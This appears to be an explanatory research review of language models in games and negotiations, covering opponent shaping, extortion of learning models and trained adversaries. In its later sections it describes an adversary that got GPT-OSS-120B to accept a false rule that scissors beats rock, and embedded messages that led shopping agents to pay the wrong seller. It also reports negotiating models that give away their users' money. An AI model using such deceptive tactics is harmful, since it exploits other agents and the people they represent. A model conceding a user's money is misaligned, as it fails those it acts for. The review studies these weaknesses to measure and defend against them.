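The agent therefore learns to benefit an opponent that has treated it well and to harm one that has not. Piche and colleagues set *β* to 0.5 and *γ* to 0.9 for the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent's advantages were 2 in the last round and 1 in the round before, their discounted sum is 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.61. If the agent now cooperates, with an advantage of −1 for itself and 3 for its opponent, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 2.61, or about 3.5. Adding this to the agent's own advantage gives about 2.5, so cooperation becomes more likely even though the agent's own advantage was negative. If the earlier advantages had been −2 and −1, the total would be about −4.5, and cooperation would become less likely.

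Duque and colleagues derive the added term by assuming that the opponent tries to maximise its own return and that it chooses a move more often the higher the return it expects from that move. The agent can therefore influence the opponent's moves by changing the returns they bring. If the opponent does something helpful in round 3, treating it well in round 4 gives it a reason to do the same again. This is why the formula multiplies the agent's past advantages by the opponent's present one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the small networks learned to play much like tit-for-tat.

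Older methods for influencing a learning opponent calculate how each update would change its weights. In LOLA, a well-known example, this computation grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes the method impractical for language models. Advantage Alignment uses only the two players' advantages instead. Training requires the opponent's rewards, but the finished model plays without them.

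### How the reciprocating agents performed

Piche and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way eight times for each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to an opponent that always defected. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split and in a similar game where players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages and can see each other's values.

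| First player | Second player | Game without messages | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

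Against greedy opponents in Trust-and-Split, the Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.3 points below the security level of 27.5, while the cooperators scored 10 points below it. The Advantage Alignment agents also somewhat exploited unconditional cooperators, earning more than these partners in both games.

Prompting alone achieved less. Piche and colleagues told a model without this training to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. The model followed the strategy in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other two games.

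In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs ended in constant greed, which the averages don't show. If those two agents averaged 27.5 with copies of themselves, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities that the model used to generate text and those that the training software calculated for the same text. This mismatch led to bad updates and eventually garbled replies. The method may also have a more basic problem. Duque and colleagues prove that the added term has no effect once both players are at an equilibrium. Constant greed by both players is an equilibrium, so the term can't move agents out of it.

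Greedy agents, like agents that always defect, are hard to exploit, so the two failed runs show up only when the agents play each other and fail to cooperate.

The method was also sensitive to its settings. With *β* at zero, every run became greedy. When *β* was too high, agents learned to do badly, because they could increase the added term by making their own advantages negative (the product of two negative numbers is positive). In the game without messages, removing the store of past opponents lowered agents' scores to the greedy level.

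The researchers tried the same settings on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a model from another family. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. The researchers didn't adjust the settings for Olmo, so the method might still work on it with different ones, but the successful results so far come from a single model family.

### New attacks on the reciprocating agents

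A defence that works against old opponents may fail against new ones, as KataGo's did. Piche and colleagues therefore froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new adversaries against them, using the same algorithm that had trained adversaries to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. The new adversaries learned to cooperate.

They did so because cooperation earned more. Always asking for ten coins earns about 27.5 points a round against a target that responds to greed by becoming greedy itself, while honest cooperation earns about 50. If the target keeps cooperating anyway, greed earns at least 52.5. The adversaries had the same selfish goal in both cases, and what they learned depended on how the target responded.

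This is the right kind of test, but it covers only one kind of attacker. Every adversary was trained to increase its own points, so none had a reason to look for ways to hurt the target that would also lose it points. The researchers also didn't try a larger adversary, or one that started with examples of successful lies. An adversary that learns to cooperate early may also stop exploring before it finds a better attack. The failed attacks show that these agents don't have the easily found weakness that GPT-OSS-120B had, but they could still have one that is harder to find.

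The average result also covers eight targets. If these included the two greedy agents, the best reply for an adversary facing either one would have been to always ask for ten, which would have averaged 27.5 points a round, compared with 25 for cooperating.

### Exploiting a model that keeps learning

Advantage Alignment is a form of opponent shaping, which an adversary can also use. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this in matrix games between two copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes. The shaper's prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, which showed how the learner's play was changing.

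The researchers trained each pair together and then had the pair play 100 games. The table shows average points per round. In their version of chicken, both players get 2 points if both swerve and −5 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
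| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner ended up cooperating almost every time with an opponent that almost always defected, although it could have guaranteed itself 1 point a round by defecting. In matching pennies, the two outcomes that favoured the shaper occurred equally often, so the learner must have played heads and tails about equally and still been predictable almost every time. The loss in chicken was less serious, because the learner still got the 1 point that a player can guarantee itself by swerving. The shaper pushed the learner into the equilibrium that favoured the shaper, whereas pairs of ordinary learners ended up in either equilibrium.

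The shaper's extra information alone didn't explain its success. An ordinary learner given a similar count of outcomes within each episode still ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, that learner at first seemed to gain an advantage, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the letters that named its opponent's moves, which also changed the opponent's starting habits. The shaper won in chicken with either set of letters. It also succeeded against learners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

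A shaper can create weaknesses in an opponent that is still learning, whereas an adversary facing a fixed strategy can only use weaknesses that already exist. If a fixed target always defects, for example, no amount of training will enable the adversary to make it cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly until the shaper was taking nearly everything. The shaper could give up points early because its training rewarded it for the total over several of the learner's updates.

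The middle stage resembles a strategy called extortion, in which a player cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its opponent. Suppose the extorter cooperates half the time after its opponent cooperates and never after it defects. A constant cooperator then averages 1.5 points to the extorter's 3.5, but it would average only 1 by always defecting. To keep cooperation worthwhile, this kind of extorter must return it more than a third of the time, which keeps its own average below 3.67. The shaper earned 3.96, so by the end the learner was cooperating even though it would have earned more by always defecting, possibly because a learner that hardly ever defects has few chances to discover that defecting is better. Continuing the learner's training against a frozen shaper would show whether it eventually escapes.

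Shaping doesn't always harm the other player. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs so that it earned most from mutual cooperation. The shaper then led the learner from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The learner's payoff for each outcome stayed the same, but its average payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

These experiments used very small models that made one-token moves and had no conversation. The results matter most for models that keep training on their interactions with others. Freezing the weights after each release would prevent this kind of shaping during use, but a model can still adapt because it reads the record of the match.

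Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied such opponents using small neural networks trained only on the prisoner's dilemma. They first trained a network against many random strategies, and it learned to work out what kind of opponent it faced and adopt a best response within a single 100-round match. They then froze its weights and trained a new network against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, using its ability to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. A frozen model can therefore still be vulnerable to shaping by an opponent, and being good at adapting can make it more vulnerable.

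When Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other, both became more cooperative, because each pushed the other to cooperate and neither could keep the larger share. Nobody has shown this shift from extortion toward cooperation in large language models, which adapt less reliably.

### Simulating the opponent during play

An adversary can also tailor its play to one opponent without training. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate with the same opponent over a series of games. Before each move, the model proposed five strategies and wrote an offer for each. A second model summarised the opponent's habits from the record of earlier games, then played the opponent in a simulation of how the negotiation would continue after each offer. The first model then made the offer with the best simulated result.

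Training against a particular model makes sense only if the best strategy depends on the opponent. Liu and colleagues proved that no single strategy is best against every opponent in their games. They also compared seven prompts, including ones for "cunning", "desperate" and "fully rational" negotiators, and found that none was consistently best.

Access to the record alone was not enough. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained over 20 games and could read all the earlier ones, their results usually changed little between the first five games and the last five. Simulation helped, but much more for some models than others. In price bargaining against Gemini, it raised Qwen3's score by 10.0 points as a buyer and 18.5 as a seller, apparently on a scale where 100 is the whole surplus. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 3.0 and 2.8 points, little more than the uncertainty in the estimates.

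In 11 of 12 comparisons across Claude, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, asking a model to do all these steps in one long piece of reasoning gave a smaller gain than running them separately. A model that can describe an opponent's habits may therefore still need outside software to use them well.

The method can also benefit both sides. In a game where players traded resources they valued differently, their combined gains were highest when both used simulation. A player that earns more by using simulation is therefore not always exploiting its opponent, so the opponent's results need checking too.

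### Specialised adversaries and better bargainers

Training a model against one opponent can teach it tricks that work only on that opponent, or it can make the model a better bargainer in general. Researchers can find out which by testing the model on opponents it was not trained against.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Gemma 4 as sellers against two frozen buyers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. They then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations with two other buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The contracts covered seven to ten issues. Some issues, such as price, were zero-sum, while others allowed trades that could benefit both sides. The seller scored between 0 and 1 for a deal and −0.3 for failing to reach one.

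The table shows how much training improved each seller's score at two learning rates, which control the size of each update.

| Parameters | Gain at the standard rate | Gain at three times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.023 | 0.089 |
| 12 billion | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| 31 billion | 0.078 | 0.080 |

The smallest model appeared unable to learn at the standard rate but improved at the higher one. A failed attempt to train a small adversary may therefore result from a badly chosen setting and be weak evidence about the target. At the higher rate, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.601 as a seller, compared with 0.515 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.504 for GPT-5.6-Terra in the same role. It had scored 0.525 before training, so training accounts for most, but not all, of its lead.

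Much of the sellers' gain came from the buyers. At the standard rate, the buyers' losses equalled 88% of the 12-billion-parameter seller's gain and 93% of the largest seller's. At the higher rate, they equalled 55% and 48%, and the two sides' combined score rose. The same kind of training can produce a seller that mostly takes more from the buyer or one that also finds better trades. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each seller only once at each rate, so they can't say how much these results would vary between runs.

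Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, also found that a trained seller still did well in kinds of market and price ranges that were not in its training. The seller dealt with several buyers and products at once and had too few messages to negotiate fully with everyone. After training, it matched or beat far larger frontier models, both in the surplus it captured and in how well it paired buyers with products.

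One of Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers was more specialised to the model family it trained against. They trained another copy of the smallest model at ten times the standard rate, and its average score rose by 0.050. But it scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers, than against Claude Sonnet 5. For the other versions of the smallest model, this difference was between 0.032 and 0.079. The specialised seller's language had also deteriorated, and in 92% of its turns, its message to the buyer contained fragments of the code for its offers. Its average score alone would have made it look like a better negotiator. Testing the adversary that beat GPT-OSS-120B on models from other families would likewise show whether it had found a weakness specific to that model or a lie that works on many models.

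## Whether models cannot play well, are not trying, or want something else

GPT-5.4 kept 44% of the surplus as a buyer, while a much smaller model trained against the same seller kept 84%. A better price was clearly available, but the gap doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 missed it. It may not know how to bargain well. In other experiments, the instructions may never have asked for hard bargaining. Or training may have led the model to value a fair split, or reaching agreement, more than the extra money.

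### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations predict different results when experimenters change the prompt, the reasoning budget or the stakes.

| Explanation | Prompt demands the highest possible payoff | More time to reason | Conceding costs the model more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Little improvement, unless the prompt also explains how to play | Improvement, if the model can work out what it is missing | Little change if the model follows a fixed habit |
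| Instructions never asked for hard play | Large improvement | Little change | Little change |
| Preference for fairness or agreement | Some improvement at most | Little change | Fewer concessions |

Missing instructions can't explain GPT-5.4's result, because its prompt told it to spend as little as possible. More reasoning hardly changed its share on closed deals. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, similarly found that larger reasoning budgets didn't reliably improve a model's bargaining. The study ran more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, bargained over treaties and set public budgets. More capable models found better joint deals and took more from weaker opponents. This suggests that skill matters, but models from different developers may also have different preferences.

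Pal and colleagues tested the effect of stakes by varying the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. As the reward for mutual defection rises, forgiving a defector sacrifices more points and restoring cooperation gains fewer. A player that cared about its opponent's points, or hoped to restart cooperation, should therefore forgive less often. Claude Sonnet 4, unlike GPT-5, didn't adjust, so its forgiveness looks more like a fixed habit than a considered preference.

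Training results are harder to interpret. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rewarding a model for its surplus more than tripled its share on closed deals. The training could have taught it new tactics, removed a reluctance to press its opponent, or both.

### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use information about their opponents. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In each negotiation, random weights determined how much each side cared about each term. The researchers scored each player's result from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal contract).

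Some players also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A seller might learn, for example, that the buyer cared greatly about a luxury interior and little about the colour, and could then offer the interior in return for a higher price. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
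|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell. The seller's drop is small enough to be partly due to chance, but nothing suggests that the list helped the seller. The scores appear to leave out failed negotiations. If those count as zero, the informed seller's average falls from about 0.39 to 0.31, while the buyer's stays at about 0.56.

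The sellers had noticed the information. Another model compared what the players said about their opponents in their private reasoning with the opponents' five highest priorities. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of informed buyers' statements were right. Sellers were slower to mention the buyer's priorities, but informed sellers also did much better than uninformed ones. These scores overstate how well the models can infer preferences, since the informed players had the answers in their prompts. Uninformed players still did better than chance, so they were learning something from the conversation.

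The problem came in the offers, where sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting much in return. When the two sides preferred different options for the car's model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

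Cosentino and colleagues then made both players plan a trade before every offer, naming something to give and something to ask for. This didn't bring informed players closer to an efficient contract, and failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. In one case, the buyer offered a better down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's ignored the trade the buyer had just suggested.

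The instructions could explain part of the result. They told players to maximise their own outcomes, but added that "Making a deal is important!" and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none. The researchers set that point at the worst contract within a player's permitted limits, so almost any permitted contract was acceptable. But buyers had the same instructions and gave away less, so the instructions alone can't explain the sellers' concessions.

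A preference for fairness also fits the results poorly, since the gap between buyers and sellers widened when sellers learned what buyers wanted. Lack of skill and a habit of pleasing customers both remain plausible. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller again helped the buyer, by 0.070, not the seller. But DeepSeek's buyers were more accommodating than Qwen's, so the habit isn't always limited to sellers.

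*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found the same gap between knowledge and action in much simpler games. Three open models played repeated games with two possible moves against opponents that chose each move with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a simple statistical tool to estimate those probabilities from a model's internal activity. In about 95% of games, a best response to this estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama 3.1, responding this way would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement.

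These models were told that all players wanted to maximise their points, so missing instructions can't explain their low payoffs. Generosity could also have lowered their payoffs, but it wouldn't explain why the models consistently favoured certain letters for their moves. They had to answer with a single letter, so they might have done better if they could reason first. Just adding the estimate to the prompt changed their moves but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

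### Signs of a preference

The dictator game is a better test of generosity because it requires almost no skill. One player divides a sum of money, and the other has no say. According to *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen comparisons of models with people, includes a 2023 study that found the same for GPT-3.5. But if the prompt doesn't ask for the highest payoff, the model may be giving what it takes to be the expected answer rather than being generous.

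The ultimatum game adds a choice for the second player, who can refuse the split and leave both with nothing. People often refuse very unequal offers. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, all the models except DeepSeek were willing to accept less than people were. A player that insisted on fairness would refuse more often, so these results fit a preference for agreement better than a preference for fairness. They also fit self-interest, since any positive amount is better than nothing, but self-interest wouldn't explain the large gifts in the dictator game.

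Players who differ in these ways can still earn similar amounts. In the chip-trading game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, people and language models earned about the same, but people sometimes made concessions to be fair, while the models accepted most offers.

If a preference is strong, telling the model to be selfish shouldn't remove it completely. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) tested this in 2,700 simulated ultimatum games by telling players to be fair, greedy or selfless. The players almost always chose a strategy that matched the instruction, but the results of both the greedy and the selfless players were less extreme than intended.

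The study suggests that training models to cooperate caused this. A pull towards even splits would explain both shortfalls, whereas generosity would explain only the first. But the results also depend on the other player, who can refuse a greedy offer. Comparing a model before and after tuning, as West and Potts did for random play, would test the explanation more directly.

### A game made of bargaining models

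A model's average score in a tournament depends on who else enters. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues in Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan accounted for this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025) by analysing the tournament itself as a game. They had agents divide items that each side valued differently, and compared nine versions of language models with agents trained by reinforcement learning and with simple hand-written strategies.

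In an *empirical meta-game*, choosing an agent counts as a single move. The researchers run many negotiations between each pair of agents and enter the average payoffs in a table. They look for an equilibrium, which is usually a mixture of agents in which no player would earn more by switching to another agent. An agent's regret is how much less it earns against that mixture than the agents in the mixture do.

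Suppose there are three agents, with these average payoffs:

| Agent | Against Flexible | Against Tough |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 5 | 2 |
| Tough | 8 | 0 |
| Yielding | 4 | 1 |

If 40% of opponents are Flexible and 60% are Tough, Flexible earns 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 and Tough earns 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. Yielding earns 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, so nobody gains by switching to it, and its regret is 1. Real payoffs are estimates from a limited number of negotiations, so Smithline and colleagues resampled their data many times and repeated the analysis to see how much the results varied.

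An agent's regret in a meta-game may not reflect a serious weakness. If the equilibrium contained no players using Smithline and colleagues' rigid "Tough" strategy, an agent could lose badly to Tough without any effect on its regret. Testing agents directly against a stubborn opponent is therefore also worthwhile. Smithline and colleagues did this with Tough and found systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models.

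An agent can score low against a rigid opponent without conceding too much. In the example above, Flexible earns only 2 against Tough, but it would earn nothing by holding out as Tough does. An agent could also score badly by refusing the only deal on offer. A preference for agreement might explain excessive concessions, but not those refusals.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit. They also did best at combining high joint payoffs with fair divisions, in which neither side would rather have the other's share. A model can therefore be fair without being easy to exploit, for example by offering an even split and refusing to give more to an opponent that demands it.

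The researchers also gave models increasing amounts of strategic guidance, which reduced blatant mistakes. The original prompt may not have included an instruction to play well, or the models may not have known how to play well without guidance. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare a prompt that includes only an instruction to get the highest payoff with one that adds advice on how to get it.

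### Poker as a test of skill

Poker removes much of this ambiguity because it is a zero-sum game with no agreement to reach. Programs that play close to equilibrium also provide an independent standard of good play.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in two simplified forms of poker. The models played 100 hands against each of several programs, including some that approximate equilibrium play. In the smaller game, Leduc Hold'em, the equilibrium program finished ahead of every model, by between 8 chips (against GPT-4o and o4-mini) and 114 (against Qwen2.5-3B). A player could win or lose up to 14 chips in one hand, so the smallest leads may be luck. In Limit Texas Hold'em, a similar program won between 57.5 and 323.5 chips from each model.

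The larger models sometimes beat programs that weren't designed to reach equilibrium. In Leduc Hold'em, GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 chips from one such program and 60.5 from another, so a complete lack of effort can't explain its losses to stronger programs.

The models' written reasoning contained several kinds of mistake. GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be a weak hand and preferred to fold, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Qwen2.5-3B concluded that it should fold and then raised. Dai and colleagues call the second mistake a "knowing–doing" gap. Models show a similar gap when they work out a randomized strategy and then pick its most likely move.

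The weakest model, Qwen2.5-3B, had more trouble getting facts right in its reasoning than acting on that reasoning. Another model scored samples of the reasoning from 0 to 2, and in Leduc Hold'em, Qwen2.5-3B got 0.18 for factual accuracy and 1.53 for acting consistently with its reasoning. o4-mini scored 1.56 and 1.85. There were only 20 samples per model, so small differences mean little.

Dai and colleagues then trained a model on about 5,000 expert examples and used reinforcement learning afterward. Its explanations sounded more professional, but its play was still not competitive. When they taught it to consult a *solver*, a program that calculates equilibrium play, the agent's results improved, but this did not show that the language model could find the right moves itself.

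In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) claim expert-level play without training or a solver during the game. They tested newer models in no-limit Texas Hold'em, a much larger game. Their software identifies the situation from the cards and the betting, and gives the model only the advice that applies. Human experts wrote this advice, which covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 kinds of hand. The software also limits how often the model can bet or call with a hand, based on the hand's strength, and usually leaves it a few reasonable actions.

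The opponent was GTO Wizard, one of the strongest poker programs. The table shows results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with standard errors.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| PokerSkill's rules without a language model | – | −132 ± 19 |

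Every version lost, but PokerSkill cut the models' average losses by about half or more. The evidence of improvement is about equally strong for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.7, the estimate is so uncertain that the improvement could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues argue that models already know a lot about poker but have trouble deciding which principle applies to a particular hand. The results only partly support this. The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt, so the rules themselves contain a lot of expertise. GPT-5.5 with the rules did clearly better than the rules alone, so the model also contributed something. The evidence that either Claude model contributed anything is much weaker.

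Some mistakes were even more basic. With an ordinary prompt, Opus 4.6 once described its cards as a worthless king and queen when it had three fours. Neither a preference for fairness nor vague instructions would make a player misread its cards.

The description "expert-level" rests largely on a comparison with Slumbot, a strong poker program that lost 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the same opponent in a separate test. Losing less to one opponent doesn't show that a player is hard to exploit. Lisý and Bowling found that poker programs with nearly equal competition results can all lose heavily to an adversary designed to beat them. PokerSkill's rules are public, so an adversary could study them before playing.

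### Is a generous model being exploited?

If a model makes concessions because its developers trained it to be fair, one view is that an opponent who profits hasn't exploited it, because the model got the kind of result it preferred. Measures based only on a player's own points can't show this. In *GTBench* (2024), a collection of strategic games for language models, GPT-4 had lower regret than other models in an auction, but higher regret than CodeLlama, a model built for programming, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4's regret was higher there because it cooperated more often. Calling this a lack of skill assumes that GPT-4 should have cared only about its own points.

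There can also be good reasons to make a model generous. If the same model represents both buyers and sellers, one user's loss from a generous price is another user's gain, while hard bargaining can leave both users without a deal.

The opposite view is that the opponent has exploited the model, because the model was negotiating for someone else. A user who asked for the lowest price didn't agree to give the seller extra money. The model's preference for an even split doesn't make up for the user's loss, just as a human agent's generosity wouldn't excuse overpaying with a client's money.

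An opponent can also use a preference for fairness to produce an unfair result. Suppose a seller's real cost is 40 and the buyer would pay up to 60. If the seller is honest, a fair-minded buyer agrees to pay 50. But if the seller claims that its cost is 52, the buyer offers 56 because this seems to split the gain equally, and keeps only 4 of the 20 points of surplus. The buyer has failed by its own standard as well as its user's, so this is exploitation on either view.

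The harder case is a model that concedes equally to honest and dishonest opponents. If its user knows and accepts this, the model is following a generous policy. But if the user asked for the best possible price, an opponent that seeks out the model for its generosity is exploiting the user, even without lying. Better bargaining skills wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the model might use them to find fair deals more efficiently.

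A player that takes too much from a shared resource may not care about the others, or it may care but look only one round ahead. To tell such cases apart, researchers need to estimate what a model values separately from how well it plays. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates both at once. It measures how much weight a model gives to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, along with how far ahead the model plans, how consistently it chooses the action it values most, and how often it repeats its last action.

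Abels and colleagues applied the method to three social dilemmas, using prompts that described 24 sets of priorities. Estimates from one game helped predict behaviour in the others, but estimates from 15 standard preference tests did not do so consistently. A model that seems generous in a simple test may therefore act differently when generosity conflicts with its other goals. To find out whether a bargaining agent prefers fair deals, researchers would do better to observe it in several games with honest opponents, then check whether the same preferences explain what it gives to an adversary.

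## Whether these weaknesses are blind spots

It matters whether language models' weaknesses are general or blind spots, because ordinary testing may not reveal a blind spot and better overall play may not remove it. A buyer that concedes too much to every seller has a general weakness. Ordinary tests will show how much it overpays, and a better bargainer should overpay less. The Go program KataGo has a blind spot, since it plays superbly until an opponent builds a ring of stones. Its users played and studied with it for about three years without exploiting this weakness, and stronger versions still had it.

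To call a language model's weakness a blind spot like KataGo's is to claim all of the following:

1. The model plays the game well in ordinary conditions.
2. Its mistake is gross, meaning that a person of ordinary skill would avoid it.
3. The mistake happens only in rare situations.
4. An opponent can create those situations through legal play.
5. The opponent profits from this mistake and isn't simply the better player.

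### The four failures compared

| | Predictable play | Cooperation with defectors | Excessive concession | Misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong in ordinary play | Not without random numbers | Some newer models | As good as people in some tests | Unclear |
| Gross mistake | Often | In older models | Sometimes, as when a buyer exceeds its budget | Sometimes, as when a model accepts a false rule |
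| Only in rare situations | No | No | No | Mostly no |
| Opponent can bring it about | Happens anyway | Yes, by defecting | Mostly happens anyway | Yes, with a message |
| Opponent isn't simply better | Yes | Yes | Often unclear | Rarely tested |

The main obstacle to calling these weaknesses blind spots is that they aren't rare. They are general tendencies that researchers found without a long search. Foster's models picked the more likely letter nearly every time, even when they had no opponent. *Beyond Reasoning* found another kind of predictability in a small version of Liar's Poker, where the bids of OpenAI models closely tracked their hands and so gave another player information. Llama 2's unconditional cooperation showed up against the simplest possible script. GPT-5.4 kept about the same share of the surplus whether or not the seller begged.

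Vulnerability to embedded instructions looks more like a blind spot, since such instructions are unusual in honest business and led some shopping agents to pay the wrong seller. But the same agents usually accepted the first proposal they received, so they weren't good at shopping even without an attack.

Wang and colleagues took a novice's ability to beat their adversary as evidence that the adversary exploited a specific weakness in KataGo. This cycle, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary, was informative because KataGo beat almost everyone else. A similar cycle is much weaker evidence of a specific weakness in a language model, because cycles can also form among players that are weak in every round. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always-paper beats always-rock, always-rock beats always-scissors, and always-scissors beats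 always-paper.

Fixing the weakness would also sacrifice more in some games than in others. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go, as a zero-sum game, has no fundamental trade-off between playing well normally and resisting attack. In principle, KataGo would lose nothing by judging rings correctly. By contrast, a buyer that stopped believing sellers would miss some good deals, and a player that stopped cooperating would earn less from honest partners.

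### A false rule of rock-paper-scissors

The closest candidate for a blind spot comes from the Trust-and-Split games that Piche and colleagues ran, where GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim that scissors beats rock. This is a glaring mistake that most children would catch.

A target that makes this mistake, asking for no coins while holding the winning hand, also gives up at least 50 points. The adversary needed only an ordinary message to cause the mistake, and an honest opponent would rarely misstate such a well-known rule.

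KataGo made a similar mistake when it gave away two stones and came into conflict with the superko rule. Tseng and colleagues find this strange because KataGo had trained under the rule and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. Giving away the stones wouldn't have helped KataGo even without superko. KataGo and GPT-OSS-120B both mishandled a rule that they should have been able to apply, but only GPT-OSS-120B had been given false information, by an opponent who misstated the rule.

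GPT-OSS-120B may not play Trust-and-Split well in ordinary conditions. Piche and colleagues describe it as too cooperative, so simply playing greedily might have worked almost as well as lying to it. They call their attack a "toy exploit" and a demonstration of "prompt-hacking".

They also don't report asking the model directly which hand wins. It would probably answer correctly, but researchers could ask again during the game, before and after the opponent's false claim. If the model gave the wrong answer only after the claim, it would be deferring to its opponent. If it still answered correctly but asked for too few coins, it would be failing to act on a rule it can apply when asked, like the poker model that decided to fold and then raised.

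Disguising the game would show whether memory plays a part. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) does this with a version of tic-tac-toe based on a magic square. In the usual form of this puzzle, players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a three-by-three grid where every line adds up to 15, so the game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe. A model that relies on remembered positions should play worse when it doesn't recognise the game. Trust-and-Split could similarly use three invented symbols, with their ranking given in the prompt. A model that still accepted a false ranking from its opponent would be trusting the opponent over its own instructions.

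More reasoning might remove the error, since both models that accepted the false rule were set to low effort. In KataGo, the effect of more search depended on the weakness. One adversary tricked KataGo into passing and won almost 100% of its games. Eight visits of search cut its win rate to 88% if it simulated KataGo's search exactly, and to 15% if it predicted KataGo's moves without simulating the search. The adversary that used rings still won most of its games at 10 million visits. If the false rule stopped working at high effort, it would be more like the passing trick.

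**Transfer to other models** is also largely untested. GPT-5 nano accepted the same lie, but from an adversary trained specifically against that model, and both targets are OpenAI models. Testing more models against only the original adversary could understate how many share the weakness.

In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a summary of the Go research, an experienced player says that the neural-network engines all misjudged the same final positions, but the adversary had memorised sequences that suited KataGo. Even after reaching a winning position, the adversary often made mistakes that KataGo didn't punish but another engine might. People who used the method usually left their opponents fewer chances to recover. Researchers could likewise write out the false rule themselves and try it on many models, to test the rule separately from the adversary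 that found it.

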